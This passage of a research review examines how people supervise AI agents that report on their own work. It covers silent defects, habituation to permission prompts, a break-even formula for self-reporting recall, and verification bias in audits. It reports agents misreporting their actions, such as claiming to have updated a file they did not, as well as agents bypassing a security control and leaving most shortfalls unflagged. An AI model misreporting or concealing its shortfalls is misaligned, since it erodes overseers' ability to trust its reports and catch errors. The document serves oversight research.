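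Pennycook and colleagues also measured what people believed and would share, not whether they checked anything. Their results with headlines therefore can't confirm the natural guess that a supervisor who thinks the other 98 files are safe will open fewer of them.

### Would it help to tell supervisors the true recall?

Measuring an agent's reporting recall and telling its supervisors the result might make them check more, but that depends on why they check too little.

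| Why the supervisor checks too little | Likely effect of learning the true recall |
|---|---|
| Overrates the agent's recall | More checking |
| Saves effort, based on a wrong guess about recall | Checking moves towards the right level |
| Doesn't consider that the agent may leave bad news out | More checking |
| Hands over responsibility without trusting the agent | Little or none |
| Has used up the time on flagged problems | Little or none |
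| Can redo only a few jobs | Perhaps a better choice of jobs, but no more of them |

When the cause is a mistaken belief, correcting it could change the supervisor's estimate a lot. A supervisor who assumes 80% recall, with a 30% failure rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, will put the chance of a shortfall after silence at 8%. If recall is actually 20%, the chance is more than three times as high.

But the true figure can also reassure people. Skitka's students thought the aid was worse than it was, so if they had been saving effort sensibly, learning the true figure should have made them watch the gauges less.

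The instructions in the headline experiment gave the share of headlines that had been checked and explained what a missing stamp meant, yet more than a third of people still misread it. Adding "TRUE" stamps cut the share of people who made this mistake by more than half, but it did so by changing what a missing stamp meant, not just by explaining it better.

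## Do supervisors of AI agents miss what nobody flags?

Someone who supervises an AI agent receives finished work, unlike most people in the warning-aid experiments. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people find errors in such work when nothing flags them.

In one study, 36 people, most of them intermediate programmers by their own account, worked on six short Python tasks. A coding agent wrote each function directly into the file. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They could submit the code only after it passed a set of automatic checks whose contents they couldn't see.

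The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks. In two others, a defect made the checks fail, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, the code had a silent defect, which the checks didn't catch. In one of these, the code was supposed to total each member's charges and refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen a nonzero balance. The instructions said that the checks covered only basic functions and that a pass didn't guarantee correct code.

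Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which there are results. In the other 43 cases, they handed in a defective program, and in 34 of those they rated their confidence that it met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so the gap overstates how much longer they spent checking. But they also rated their checking as more thorough when they fixed the defect (4.14 out of 5, compared with 3.49). They seem to have had some idea of when they had checked less, though they were not much less confident in the result.

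The checks passed the agent's first version in four of every six tasks, and two of those four had a defect, so a pass lowered the chance of a defect only from 67% to 50%. Participants couldn't have known these rates at the start. After three tasks, they saw how their first three solutions had done, but their average confidence on silent-defect tasks fell only from 4.17 to 4.09.

The silence in this experiment came from the automatic checks, not from an agent that could have flagged the defect and didn't. People might trust an agent's silence less than a test result, or more if it comes with a fluent explanation. The experiment had no group that worked without the checks, so it can't show how many of the 43 defects people would have found without the reassurance of a pass. It doesn't fairly compare silent and visible defects either, because participants couldn't hand in a program until the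 checks passed.

### Where the checking failed

Dissanayake and colleagues traced what each participant did before handing in a program with a silent defect.

| How far the participant got | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
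| Recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking of their own, so requiring supervisors to run at least one extra check would have changed very little. The most common problem was that the check couldn't have revealed the defect. Some participants asked the agent to check its own code without saying what to look for, and others reran an example that the code already handled. One participant said of the example and the automatic checks, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct".

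People noticed 32 of the 71 defects, or 45%, counting the four they recognised but couldn't fix. In just five cases, someone had the evidence in front of them and failed to see what it meant. Here, at least, people missed defects far more often because they searched in the wrong places than because they were reluctant to act on suspicious evidence.

Supervisors need to understand the work to know what to check. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often delegated work to agents did no better than people who rarely did.

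Results varied even more between defects than between programmers. Participants fixed the refund error in nine of 12 cases, but only one of 12 noticed that another program wrongly merged back-to-back classes. Their average confidence was above 4 for both. The overall figure of 39% is an average over six defects, so a different six could have produced a very different number.

Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after they had seen their results. They were no more likely to do extra checks in the second round, but more of the checks addressed a specific requirement, and participants more often understood what they found. One participant said an unexpected failure in the first round had made them suspect a trap in the questions.

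Some of the improvement may come from practice, but feedback also helped readers in the disclosure experiment. Supervisors seldom get feedback, so the first-round figure probably better reflects ordinary work.

### After a visible failure

In interviews before the experiment, some AI users said that an obvious mistake jolted them into paying attention again. Dissanayake and colleagues therefore looked at how often participants fixed silent defects that came after a visible failure. Participants fixed 12 of 24 when the defect was in the next task, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between.

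If this result holds up, a single success is enough to undo the extra care that a failure prompts. But the 11 cases come from only six people. The order of tasks also differed between the groups, and some defects were much harder to find than others. The difference remained statistically significant after adjusting for each task's difficulty, but that adjustment is rough because it is based on about 12 attempts per task.

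Comparison with the rounds in which the silent defect came before the visible failure gives another reason for doubt. Participants fixed 39% of those defects, so 50% is only modestly higher, while 9% is far lower. If people's attention had merely faded after the correct task, their performance should have returned to about 39%. A success after a failure may make people less careful than they were at the start, but chance seems at least as likely an explanation. The 39% also isn't a clean baseline, since half of those cases were in the second round, after everyone had encountered a visible failure in the first.

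The counts are also slightly inconsistent. Dissanayake and colleagues put the overall rate after a visible failure at 40%, which would be 14 of 35, but the successes in the two groups, 12 and 1, add up to 13. One more success in the smaller group would double its rate. They call the evidence suggestive, and it probably doesn't support a stronger claim.

### What users say is hard to notice

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities. With the help of a language model, they found 4,367 posts in which people using agents in their own work described an agent handling a task in a way they didn't want, and sorted these failures into 23 kinds. In about one in ten of the failures, the agent misreported its own actions. One user later discovered that an agent had not properly updated one of 15 files, though it had reported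 doing so.

These posts can't show how common silent failures are, because users don't post about failures they never notice. Mittal and colleagues instead turned the posts into short scenarios and asked 73 experienced users to rate them. Each person rated five kinds of failure on how serious they were and how easy they would be to notice.

Participants tended to rate more severe kinds of failure as harder to notice. The rank correlation between severity and ease of noticing was −0.61, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders. The failures they rated as both severe and hard to notice included an agent falsely reporting its own actions and bypassing a security control. They considered it much less serious when an agent stopped before the task was done.

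If the ratings are right, an agent or a supervisor could have good average recall and still miss the most damaging shortfalls, as in the earlier example with obvious and subtle shortfalls. But the ratings are opinions about scenarios, and nobody measured whether the participants would have noticed the failures. Participants may also have judged a failure to be serious partly because it seemed hard to notice, in which case the correlation is weaker evidence about the actual damage.

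Participants who said they had experienced a failure rated it easier to notice than did those who hadn't experienced it but thought it could happen. Experience may have taught them what to look for. But people can report a failure only if they noticed it at some point, so those for whom it was hardest to notice may be among the participants who said they hadn't experienced it.

### How review changes with experience

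The laboratory tasks took minutes, but people who work with agents may review their output for months. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, a person can approve an agent's pull request, ask for changes or just comment. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,429 reviews made over seven months of 2025 by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten agent pull requests. The table compares the first and last tenth of each person's reviews.

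| Measure | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

In the same projects, the approval rate for pull requests written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers hadn't become more lenient about everything. Yu and colleagues think the best explanation is habituation, meaning that reviewers got used to approving agents' work and inspected it less. They point out that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most.

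That pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because comments show how many problems a reviewer raised, not how much code they read. Reviewers who read just as closely would also approve more and comment less if the code got better. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of code quality, and the agents received updates during the period.

When they took both experience and date into account, they also found that approval rose with the number of reviews a person had done and hardly at all with the date. This counts against the idea that approval rose simply because the agents got better, since better agents should have helped new and experienced reviewers alike. But reviewers may also have learned which tasks to give an agent and how to describe them, so the code they reviewed would have improved as they gained experience.

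*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports an opposite trend. Agents' pull requests were more likely than people's to get no review, but the share without a review fell steadily. Both trends could be real, because projects may have started to require reviews of agents' code while reviewers became more lenient.

Experienced users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also supervise it differently from new users. By default at the time, the agent asked for permission before each action, but users could approve everything automatically. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the work that follows one user message), compared with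 5% for new users.

Anthropic suggests that experienced users still supervise the agent by watching it and stepping in when needed. It also mentions two other possible explanations, that the default setting pushes newcomers towards approving each action and that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks.

Users can interrupt an agent only when they see a reason to. Most often, they interrupted to supply missing information or a correction, or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If an agent leaves a file unopened and doesn't report it, users see no such reason to interrupt. These data don't show whether anyone checked the finished work.

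Anthropic later tested whether people read the permission requests (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). While 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, the researchers replaced one request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after at least 50 requests.

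Better work by the agent can't explain this decline, since the command was dangerous no matter how well the agent had behaved before. The result is therefore stronger evidence of habituation than the GitHub reviews, although testers who clicked through requests quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 of them. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a destructive command couldn't damage anything they cared about. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which it used to justify replacing most requests with an automatic check. The dangerous command was also displayed on the screen, so this wasn't a case of silence.

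Ordinary users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes, so they evidently don't approve everything out of habit. They may save their attention for decisions where it matters more.

### Misplaced trust or efficient delegation?

Checking less can be reasonable, because auditing reliable work can take more time than it saves. A developer whose agent used to fail on 30% of tasks and now fails on 2% should check less.

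Experienced developers describe roughly the same habits. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 of them for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and concluded that the developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight. They put effort into setting limits and planning with the agent beforehand, and some treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct. Twelve of the 17 worked for the same company as the interviewers, so other workplaces may differ. Likewise, one participant in the programming experiment said that the tasks had felt low-stakes and that they would have checked an important task more.

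Results from real sessions give this reading some support. For Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, a model rated how well each user understood the task. Each message from an expert set off about 12 actions by the agent, compared with five for a novice. Sessions by users rated intermediate or higher had a verified success 28% to 33% of the time, compared with 15% for novices. If delegating more were mainly a sign of carelessness, we might expect experts to succeed less often than novices.

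But "verified" here means that the transcript contained firm evidence of success, such as passing tests or saved work. The code with silent defects in the programming experiment also passed its tests, so a session that ended with such a defect could count as a success for the expert who missed it.

The participants' confidence is the best evidence for misplaced trust. Someone who knowingly skips a check to save time should be less sure of the result. Yet most of those who missed a silent defect were nearly certain that their program met all the requirements, even though the instructions had warned them about the checks and they rated their own checking as less thorough. Saving the effort may have been reasonable with nothing at stake in the test, but they were still wrong about their programs. Assuming no participant broke a correct program, about 30% of the programs whose first version had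 passed the checks still had a defect at the end.

The experiment may exaggerate how badly people judge code in their daily work. Two thirds of the agent's programs had a defect, probably far more than the participants were used to. If code that passes its tests is usually fine in their own work, high confidence after a pass is reasonable there. The mammography readers made the same kind of error when they read a set of X-rays on which their software did unusually badly.

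Telling the two readings apart in ordinary work would require knowing how many shortfalls remain in the work people accept, what harm they cause, and whether their number changes as people check less. The GitHub reviews and Claude Code sessions show what people approved or interrupted, but not how much of the accepted work was later found to fall short.

### The missing experiment

There seems to be no published experiment that varies an agent's reporting recall and measures how carefully people then check its work. Such an experiment would give three groups of supervisors the same work with the same shortfalls. The first group's agent would have flagged 90% of its shortfalls in earlier tasks, the second group's would have flagged 30%, and the third group's would report nothing about how the work went. Researchers would then count the unflagged shortfalls each group caught, to see whether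 people check less as recall rises and whether they cut their checking by more than the agent's silence justifies.

The drone experiment by Jackson and colleagues varied how often a warning aid missed dangers, but the misses were easy to see. The aid also monitored for dangers as they arose instead of reporting on its own finished work.

*Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025) compares people who looked for visual defects in video games with and without an AI aid. When the aid had missed a defect, people using it were right 24.6% of the time, while people without it were right 34.8% of the time on the same kind of case. A third group, which had the aid and detailed background knowledge, was right 35.7% of the time. So the silence of a modern AI aid can lower detection, much as the silence of older warning aids did, and knowing what to look for may prevent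 the loss. The comparison doesn't show how the loss would change if the aid caught more or fewer defects.

The closest evidence on whether people would notice an agent's low recall comes from *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), an experiment that varied whether an AI's stated confidence matched its accuracy. Only 26% of those who worked with an overconfident AI recognised it as overconfident. The rate of misuse, or unwarranted reliance on the AI, was 41% in that group, compared with 28% among people whose AI stated its confidence accurately. Low recall is probably harder to spot than overconfidence, because the AI displays its confidence with each answer, whereas an unflagged shortfall leaves people nothing to compare with the outcome until someone finds it.

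Flags might also replace people's own checking, even when they don't increase trust. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) tested different ways of showing how uncertain an AI was about its answers. One format made people check outside sources less without making them agree with the AI more. The paper suggests that people used the uncertainty marks as a substitute for looking elsewhere. A supervisor could treat an agent's flags the same way, but the experiment varied how finely the marks divided up the answer, not what share of the errors they caught.

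Records of ordinary chats show how often people openly question an AI. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 489,283 exchanges. Where the AI had made a claim or recommendation that could be checked, users asked for support or disputed it in 28.7% of their replies. Expressions of uncertainty were associated with both reactions, slightly more with requests for support than with disputes. But users chose their own questions, and someone who quietly looked up the answer elsewhere would count as having accepted it. Chat users also see the whole answer, unlike a supervisor who reads only a report. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that even people who can read an agent's steps miss small but important errors.

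Together with the earlier experiments on warning aids, these studies make it likely that an agent's silence would make people check less. The share of problems that people caught fell by 10 percentage points in the game tests and by 38 in the flight simulator, but no experiment shows how far it would fall for people supervising an agent with a given recall.

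## When does a self-reporting agent leave oversight worse off than one that reports nothing?

An agent that flags some of its shortfalls makes those easier to catch. But people tend to check less when no warning appears, so the shortfalls it doesn't flag may become harder to catch than if it had never reported on its work at all. Whether the gain outweighs the loss depends on the agent's recall, *r*, and on three miss rates:

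- *n* is the share of shortfalls the supervisor misses when the agent delivers the same work with no report on how it went.
- *h* is the share they miss among the shortfalls the agent flags.
- *s* is the share they miss among the shortfalls it is silent about.

*h* is rarely zero, because people dismiss some correct warnings. In Lyell and colleagues' prescribing experiment, some students overrode a correct alert on the grounds that the dose was the patient's usual one.

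The agent flags a share *r* of its shortfalls and is silent about the other 1 − *r*. Self-reporting therefore reduces the number of missed shortfalls if

*r* × *h* + (1 − *r*) × *s* < *n*

and solving for *r* gives the break-even recall:

*r* > (*s* − *n*) / (*s* − *h*)

The numerator is the loss on each shortfall the agent doesn't flag, compared with having no reports. The denominator is that loss plus *n* − *h*, the gain on each shortfall it does flag. If the loss and the gain are equal, the agent has to flag at least half of its shortfalls to leave oversight no worse off than if it reported nothing.

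Lyell and colleagues found that students missed 49.1% of errors without the alert system, 8.3% when it gave an alert and 77.8% when it was on but silent. An alert therefore lowered the miss rate by about 41 percentage points, and silence raised it by about 29. This puts the break-even recall at 41%, so if the system flags a smaller share of the errors, students miss more than they would without it.

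The agents that Smyth and colleagues tested had a recall of 19.6%. If their supervisors behaved like the students, the supervisors would miss 64% of the shortfalls, compared with 49% if the agents had reported nothing. With Claude Opus 5, which had the highest recall of the twelve models, supervisors would miss almost exactly the same share as they would without reports. With any of the other eleven, they would miss more.

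This calculation is only an illustration, because it combines data on medical students checking prescriptions with data on coding agents reviewing files. Nobody seems to have measured the three miss rates for people who supervise agents. The students' miss rate after silence may also be too high to apply to supervisors, because the silence always came with a false alert about another medicine. If that false alert caused half of the rise in missed errors, the break-even recall drops to 26%, and supervisors of an agent with 19.6% recall would miss 53% of errors, slightly more than with no reports. At that recall, self-reporting helps if silence raises the miss rate by less than about ten percentage points.

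### People who check well have more to lose

The formula uses the same *n* for flagged and unflagged shortfalls, which is fair for the prescribing experiment because Lyell and colleagues assigned the scenarios to the conditions at random. An agent doesn't choose at random which shortfalls to flag, so the two groups may differ in how hard they are for a person to find. The gain then has to be calculated from the miss rate without reports for the shortfalls the agent flags, and the loss from the miss rate without reports for those it doesn't. The table does this for two of the other experiments on warning aids.

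| Experiment | Gain per flagged problem | Loss per silent problem | Break-even recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribing | 41 points | 29 points | 41% |
| Flight simulation | 13 points | 38 points | 75% |
| Mammograms | at most 10 points | 25 points | at least 71% |

The aid in the flight simulator announced 94% of events, well above its break-even point, and the students did better with it overall. For the mammograms, the table uses an assumption favorable to the software. Readers without the software missed only 10% of the cancers that it marked correctly, so its marks could have raised detection of those cancers by at most 10 percentage points. Readers who used it detected a slightly smaller share of them.

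Break-even recall is higher in these two experiments mainly because people caught most of the flagged problems anyway. Without seeing the labels, the radiologists in the chest X-ray study missed under 3% of the cancers labelled "Normal". If the other cancers were as easy for them, an aid would need about 90% recall to do no harm.

By the same arithmetic, self-reporting helps when people hardly check. Suppose a supervisor reads only a one-page brief and would miss 95% of skipped files without a report on coverage. Silence can raise that miss rate by at most five points, while a flag that works as well as an alert did for the students lowers it by almost 87. Break-even recall is then about 5%, and even the 19.6% in OverclaimBench is well above that. An admission that the agent left 113 proofs unread is valuable because a reader of the finished report would probably never have found out.

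A self-reporting agent does the most damage where its reports replace careful checking, and can do little where the team already accepts everything. A team that inspects an agent's work closely should want high recall before it lets the agent's reports influence how much it inspects.

### When the agent and the person miss the same things

A shortfall that an agent misses may also be hard for a person to notice, because both work from the same evidence. For instance, a faulty step in a proof can look like the familiar argument to both a model and a tired mathematician.

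Readers working without the software missed 54% of the cancers it left unmarked on mammograms, but only 10% of those it marked correctly. In *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, Allegretto interviews the researcher Verboom, who similarly found that radiologists made more mistakes on exams where an AI was more uncertain.

Self-reporting does less good and less harm when the agent and the supervisor tend to miss the same shortfalls. The supervisor would have caught most of the flagged shortfalls without the agent's reports and missed most of the unflagged ones. Suppose an agent flags half of its shortfalls and the supervisor acts on every flag. If the supervisor would otherwise have missed half of the flagged shortfalls and half of the unflagged ones, the flags reduce the share of shortfalls missed by 25 percentage points. If the supervisor would otherwise have missed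 20% of the flagged shortfalls and 80% of the unflagged ones, the flags reduce that share by only 10 points. The most that the agent's silence could add to the share missed also falls from 25 points to 10.

Some subtle shortfalls are likely to escape both the agent and the supervisor. For this reason, *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2002) treats the person and the tool as one system. The system's reliability often depends on the two failing in different ways, which testing each separately can't show.

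Some unreported shortfalls are easy to spot, though. The agents in OverclaimBench mostly missed defects because they hadn't read the relevant lines, and someone who opened the right file might see the defect at once. In these cases, a supervisor loses the most by not looking.

### Can better recall make things worse?

So far we have assumed that the miss rates stay constant. But a supervisor who learns that an agent usually admits its problems may check its silent reports less, so more shortfalls could get through as a result of the agent improving.

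Suppose the supervisor catches every shortfall the agent flags. If the agent flags 50% of shortfalls and checking catches half of the rest, 25% of all shortfalls go undetected. If the agent improves and flags 70%, but checking catches only 10% of the rest, 27% go undetected, which is slightly worse despite the agent's much better reporting.

Checking has to fall sharply for this to happen. The improvement cuts the unflagged shortfalls from 50% to 30% of the total, so the supervisor still misses fewer shortfalls than before if they catch more than about 17% of the unflagged ones. If recall rose above 75%, they would miss fewer even if they stopped checking silent reports altogether, because fewer than 25% of the shortfalls would remain unflagged. The prescribing figures imply a similar threshold at a recall of about 56%, above which students who never looked for an unflagged error would still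 have missed fewer errors in total than students without alerts.

### How monitoring changes with reliability

Psychologists have long tested whether people monitor an aid less as it becomes more reliable. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for malfunctions. The routine's reliability was its recall, the share of malfunctions it detected. Reliability stayed constant for some people, at either a high or a low level, and switched between the two every ten minutes for others.

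After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing the malfunctions it missed. This suggests that people settle into habits when an aid behaves predictably. It doesn't show that high recall made them careless, because the constant group included people whose routine had low recall.

In a second experiment, where watching for malfunctions was the only task, people detected them very efficiently, however reliable the aid was. That result may not apply to a supervisor with a single report to read, because Lyell and colleagues' students also had only one main task, and they missed far more errors when the alert system was silent. According to Lyell and colleagues, the prevailing view is that automation bias arises only when people are doing several tasks at once, but some earlier studies had found it in people with a single task.

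*Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) gives more direct evidence on reliability. In two studies, people flew a simulated aircraft while watching its displays for failures. Monitoring got worse as the system became more reliable, as people gained experience with it, and when the displays were more demanding. *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity* (Bailey, 2004) apparently reports the same two studies and adds that people with more trust in the automation monitored it less well.

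These experiments show the direction of the change, but the trade-off depends on its size. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) provides the best estimate, using pooled data from 22 studies of people who used a warning aid while doing a second task. For each percentage point by which the aid's silence became more trustworthy, people accepted it without checking about 0.9 points more often. They also cross-checked it about 0.9 points less often, but the data for that came from only two articles.

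"More trustworthy" here means that a larger share of silences were correct, which is 1 − *q* in the earlier formula. With a 30% failure rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, raising recall from 50% to 70% raises that share from 81.6% to 88.1%. On Schuler's estimate, cross-checking would then fall by about six points, whereas the example in which better recall did harm required a 40-point fall. If checking fell from 50% to 44%, the share of shortfalls that go undetected would drop from 25% to about 17%.

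Reliance may rise more steeply with reliability when an aid is already very reliable. Schuler describes an experiment by Gérard and Manzey in which people accepted silence about 25% less often when the share of correct silences fell from 98% to 93%. With the same failure and false-alarm rates, the opposite change corresponds to an agent improving its recall from 83% to 95%. Unflagged shortfalls would fall by nearly three quarters. Even if the extra reliance raised the supervisor's miss rate on these shortfalls by 25 percentage points, the total number missed would grow only if the supervisor had previously missed fewer than about 9% of them, and few participants in these experiments were that thorough.

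Better recall could therefore make oversight worse, but this seems unlikely once people already use an agent's reports. The bigger risk is starting to use them when recall is low. The alert system lowered the students' performance on unflagged errors by 29 points, even though it failed in half the scenarios where it was on.

Schuler also cites a review by Wickens and Dixon, who found that warning aids did more harm than good when they were right less than about 70% of the time. That figure can't serve as a break-even recall for agents, because an agent that never flags anything is "right" 70% of the time if 30% of its runs have a shortfall.

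### What more warnings cost

An agent can usually increase its recall by flagging more readily, but it will then also raise more false alarms. Gadala, Strigini and Ayton (2021) tested this trade-off with a simulated spell checker in *Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools*. Each of 47 people edited two easy and two difficult texts under a time limit. A sensitive version of the tool highlighted suspect words in one text of each kind, and a stricter version highlighted fewer words in the other two.

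In an easy text, the sensitive version flagged all 13 planted misspellings and nine correct words. The stricter one flagged seven of the misspellings and three correct words. Each made nine mistakes, but recall was 100% for the sensitive version and 54% for the stricter one.

Nearly doubling recall helped the average editor surprisingly little. In the easy texts, people left an average of 6.8 errors with the sensitive version and 7.5 with the stricter one, including errors they had introduced into correct words. In the difficult texts, the averages were 11.6 and 12.0.

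These averages hide differences between stronger and weaker editors. On the easy texts, the stronger editors left 30% fewer errors with the sensitive version than with the stricter one, while the weaker editors did better with the stricter one. Perhaps the stronger editors could tell which flags were false. On the difficult texts, the weaker editors did better with the sensitive version, and the setting made almost no difference to the stronger ones. Gadala and colleagues suggest that some words were so hard that even good spellers couldn't decide what to do when the tool was right.

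The statistical support for these patterns is uneven. On the easy texts, the interaction between ability and setting was significant in only one of four analyses, but the three-way interaction between ability, setting and difficulty was significant in three of four. Nobody edited without the tool, so the experiment can't show whether either setting was worse than having no tool.

Gadala and colleagues also asked people which version they preferred. The 35 who had a preference were not significantly more likely to pick the version that had worked better for them. A supervisor's impression that an agent warns too much or too little may therefore be a poor guide to how the agent should report.

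### Attention saved and attention lost

All of these comparisons count missed shortfalls but ignore the time people spend finding them. They therefore understate the value of self-reporting, because flags also help a supervisor decide where to look.

Suppose 300 of an agent's 1,000 runs have a shortfall, and a supervisor has time to audit 300 runs. An audit always finds a shortfall if there is one. Without reports, the supervisor audits at random and catches about 90. Now suppose the agent flags 20% of the runs with shortfalls and 5% of the sound ones. That makes 95 flags, 60 of them correct. If the supervisor audits those 95 runs and a random 205 of the rest, they catch about 114 shortfalls.

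They could instead catch the original 90 with only 208 audits and spend the remaining time on something else. Self-reporting would leave more shortfalls undetected only if they audited fewer than about 113 of the 905 silent runs. So even poor recall is useful to someone who keeps checking enough of the silent runs. The students in the prescribing experiment didn't check enough, so an aid with the same recall would have harmed them.

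Radiology offers some evidence that people can safely review less when AI shares the work. The screening method that Allegretto describes, which combines AI with human readers, cut radiologists' workload by 38% without changing how many cancers they detected. But that method determines which exams people read, rather than leaving each radiologist to decide how much attention to give an exam in which the AI flagged nothing.

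A supervisor who checks less may also be making a sensible choice. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models a person who can either follow an AI's advice or put in the effort to find the right answer. If the advice is worthless, they always check and are always right. If it is perfect, they never need to check. When the advice is somewhere between the two, they skip the check whenever it leaves little enough doubt, and some of those decisions are wrong. A more accurate AI can therefore lead to less accurate decisions.

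In this model, the person is no worse off, because the effort they save outweighs their losses from the extra mistakes. The loss matters when it falls on somebody else. For example, a developer who skips the check on the billing service saves an afternoon but puts customers' card numbers at risk.

Dell'Acqua tested the prediction on 181 professional recruiters, who each judged 44 job applications. Some used an AI that was right about 85% of the time, and others used one that was right about 75% of the time. Those with the better AI spent less time on each application, followed its advice more automatically and judged less accurately. The AI gave advice on every applicant and didn't report on work of its own, so the experiment tests how an AI's quality affects effort, not how its silence does. Still, knowing an aid's quality evidently doesn't guarantee that people check enough, since the recruiters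 knew how accurate their AI was, had practised with it and could earn a bonus for accuracy.

How well supervisors use an agent's reports may depend on which accuracy figure they know. In one experiment that Schuler reviews, telling people an aid's recall and how often it correctly stayed silent didn't improve their performance. In another, telling people how often a particular reading from the aid was right led them to rely on it more appropriately. These were different tasks, so the comparison is loose, but recall would be harder to use because a supervisor also needs the failure rate and Bayes' rule to work out the chance that a silent run has a shortfall. Schuler cites a study in which 48 physicians got a similar calculation right in 10% of cases when they had probabilities and in 46% when they had counts. "Of the last 100 silent reports we audited, 18 had a shortfall" would be easier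 to act on than "recall is 50%".

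## How can a supervisor find out whether an agent's silence means anything?

Someone has to audit 100 silent reports to find that 18 of them had a shortfall. Supervisors probably seldom do this, because the flagged reports take up their time.

The earlier agent, with 20% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate, flags 60 of the 300 shortfalls in 1,000 runs and wrongly flags 35 sound runs. A supervisor who audits only those 95 runs won't learn of the other 240 shortfalls, so the agent will seem to have reported everything that went wrong.

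### Verification bias

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. They can measure a test's accuracy only on patients whose true condition they know, and doctors mostly investigate the patients who tested positive. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives the blood test for prostate cancer as an example. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose result is above a threshold, so they know little about how many men below it have cancer.

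Auditing a few silent runs doesn't remove the bias if the supervisor pools the results with those from flagged runs. Suppose they audit all 95 flagged runs and a random 5% of the 905 silent ones, which is about 45 runs. On average they will find 60 shortfalls among the flagged runs and 12 among the silent ones. The agent flagged 60 of these 72 shortfalls, so its recall appears to be 83%.

But the supervisor opened every flagged run and only one in 20 silent runs. Each shortfall found in the silent sample therefore represents about 20 among all the silent runs.

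| | Flagged runs (all audited) | Silent runs audited | All silent runs, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortfall | 60 | 12 | 240 |
| Sound | 35 | 33 | 660 |

Scaling the 12 up to 240 gives the true recall of 60 out of 300, or 20%. Begg and Greenes published this kind of correction for medical tests in 1983.

The uncorrected audits also exaggerate the agent's false-alarm rate. The agent had flagged 35 of the 68 sound runs the supervisor opened, or 51%, but its real false-alarm rate is 5%. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes the same two errors in medical studies, which overstate a test's sensitivity and understate its specificity when only patients with a positive result get the definitive test. A supervisor misled by the 51% figure might tell the agent to warn less often, although it already fails to report four in five shortfalls.

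An error of this size isn't unusual. In an illustration by Cronin and Vickers, 500 people have a scan for cancer. Of the 100 with an abnormal scan, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with a normal scan, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in five. Counting only the people who had biopsies puts the scan's sensitivity at 91%, but correcting for those who didn't lowers it to 57%.

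Trained researchers overlook the problem too. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites Greenes and Begg's review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, which found that 26% had unrecognised verification bias.

### Filling in the outcomes nobody saw

Experiments on selective feedback, in which people find out whether they were right only after deciding one way, give some reason to doubt that supervisors will learn from long experience to allow for the runs they never opened. *Effect of Conditional Feedback on Learning* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) gives the example of a police officer who learns whether a suspect is a drug dealer only by searching them, and so doesn't find out about the people they let pass.

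In *Constructivist Coding* (2007), Elwin, Juslin and colleagues asked 64 people to use four pieces of information, such as the number of staff, to pick companies they expected to make a profit. Half of the companies were profitable. During training, one group learned the result for every company, while the other learned the results only for the companies it picked. Ghaffarzadegan reports that in a later test without feedback, the first group picked 52% of the companies and the second picked 33%.

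Elwin and colleagues think that people filled in the missing results with what they had expected. Someone who rejected a company assumed it was unprofitable, and so came to underestimate how many companies were profitable. A supervisor might treat silent reports the same way. They would remember each run they accepted without opening as another success, and grow more confident without learning anything new.

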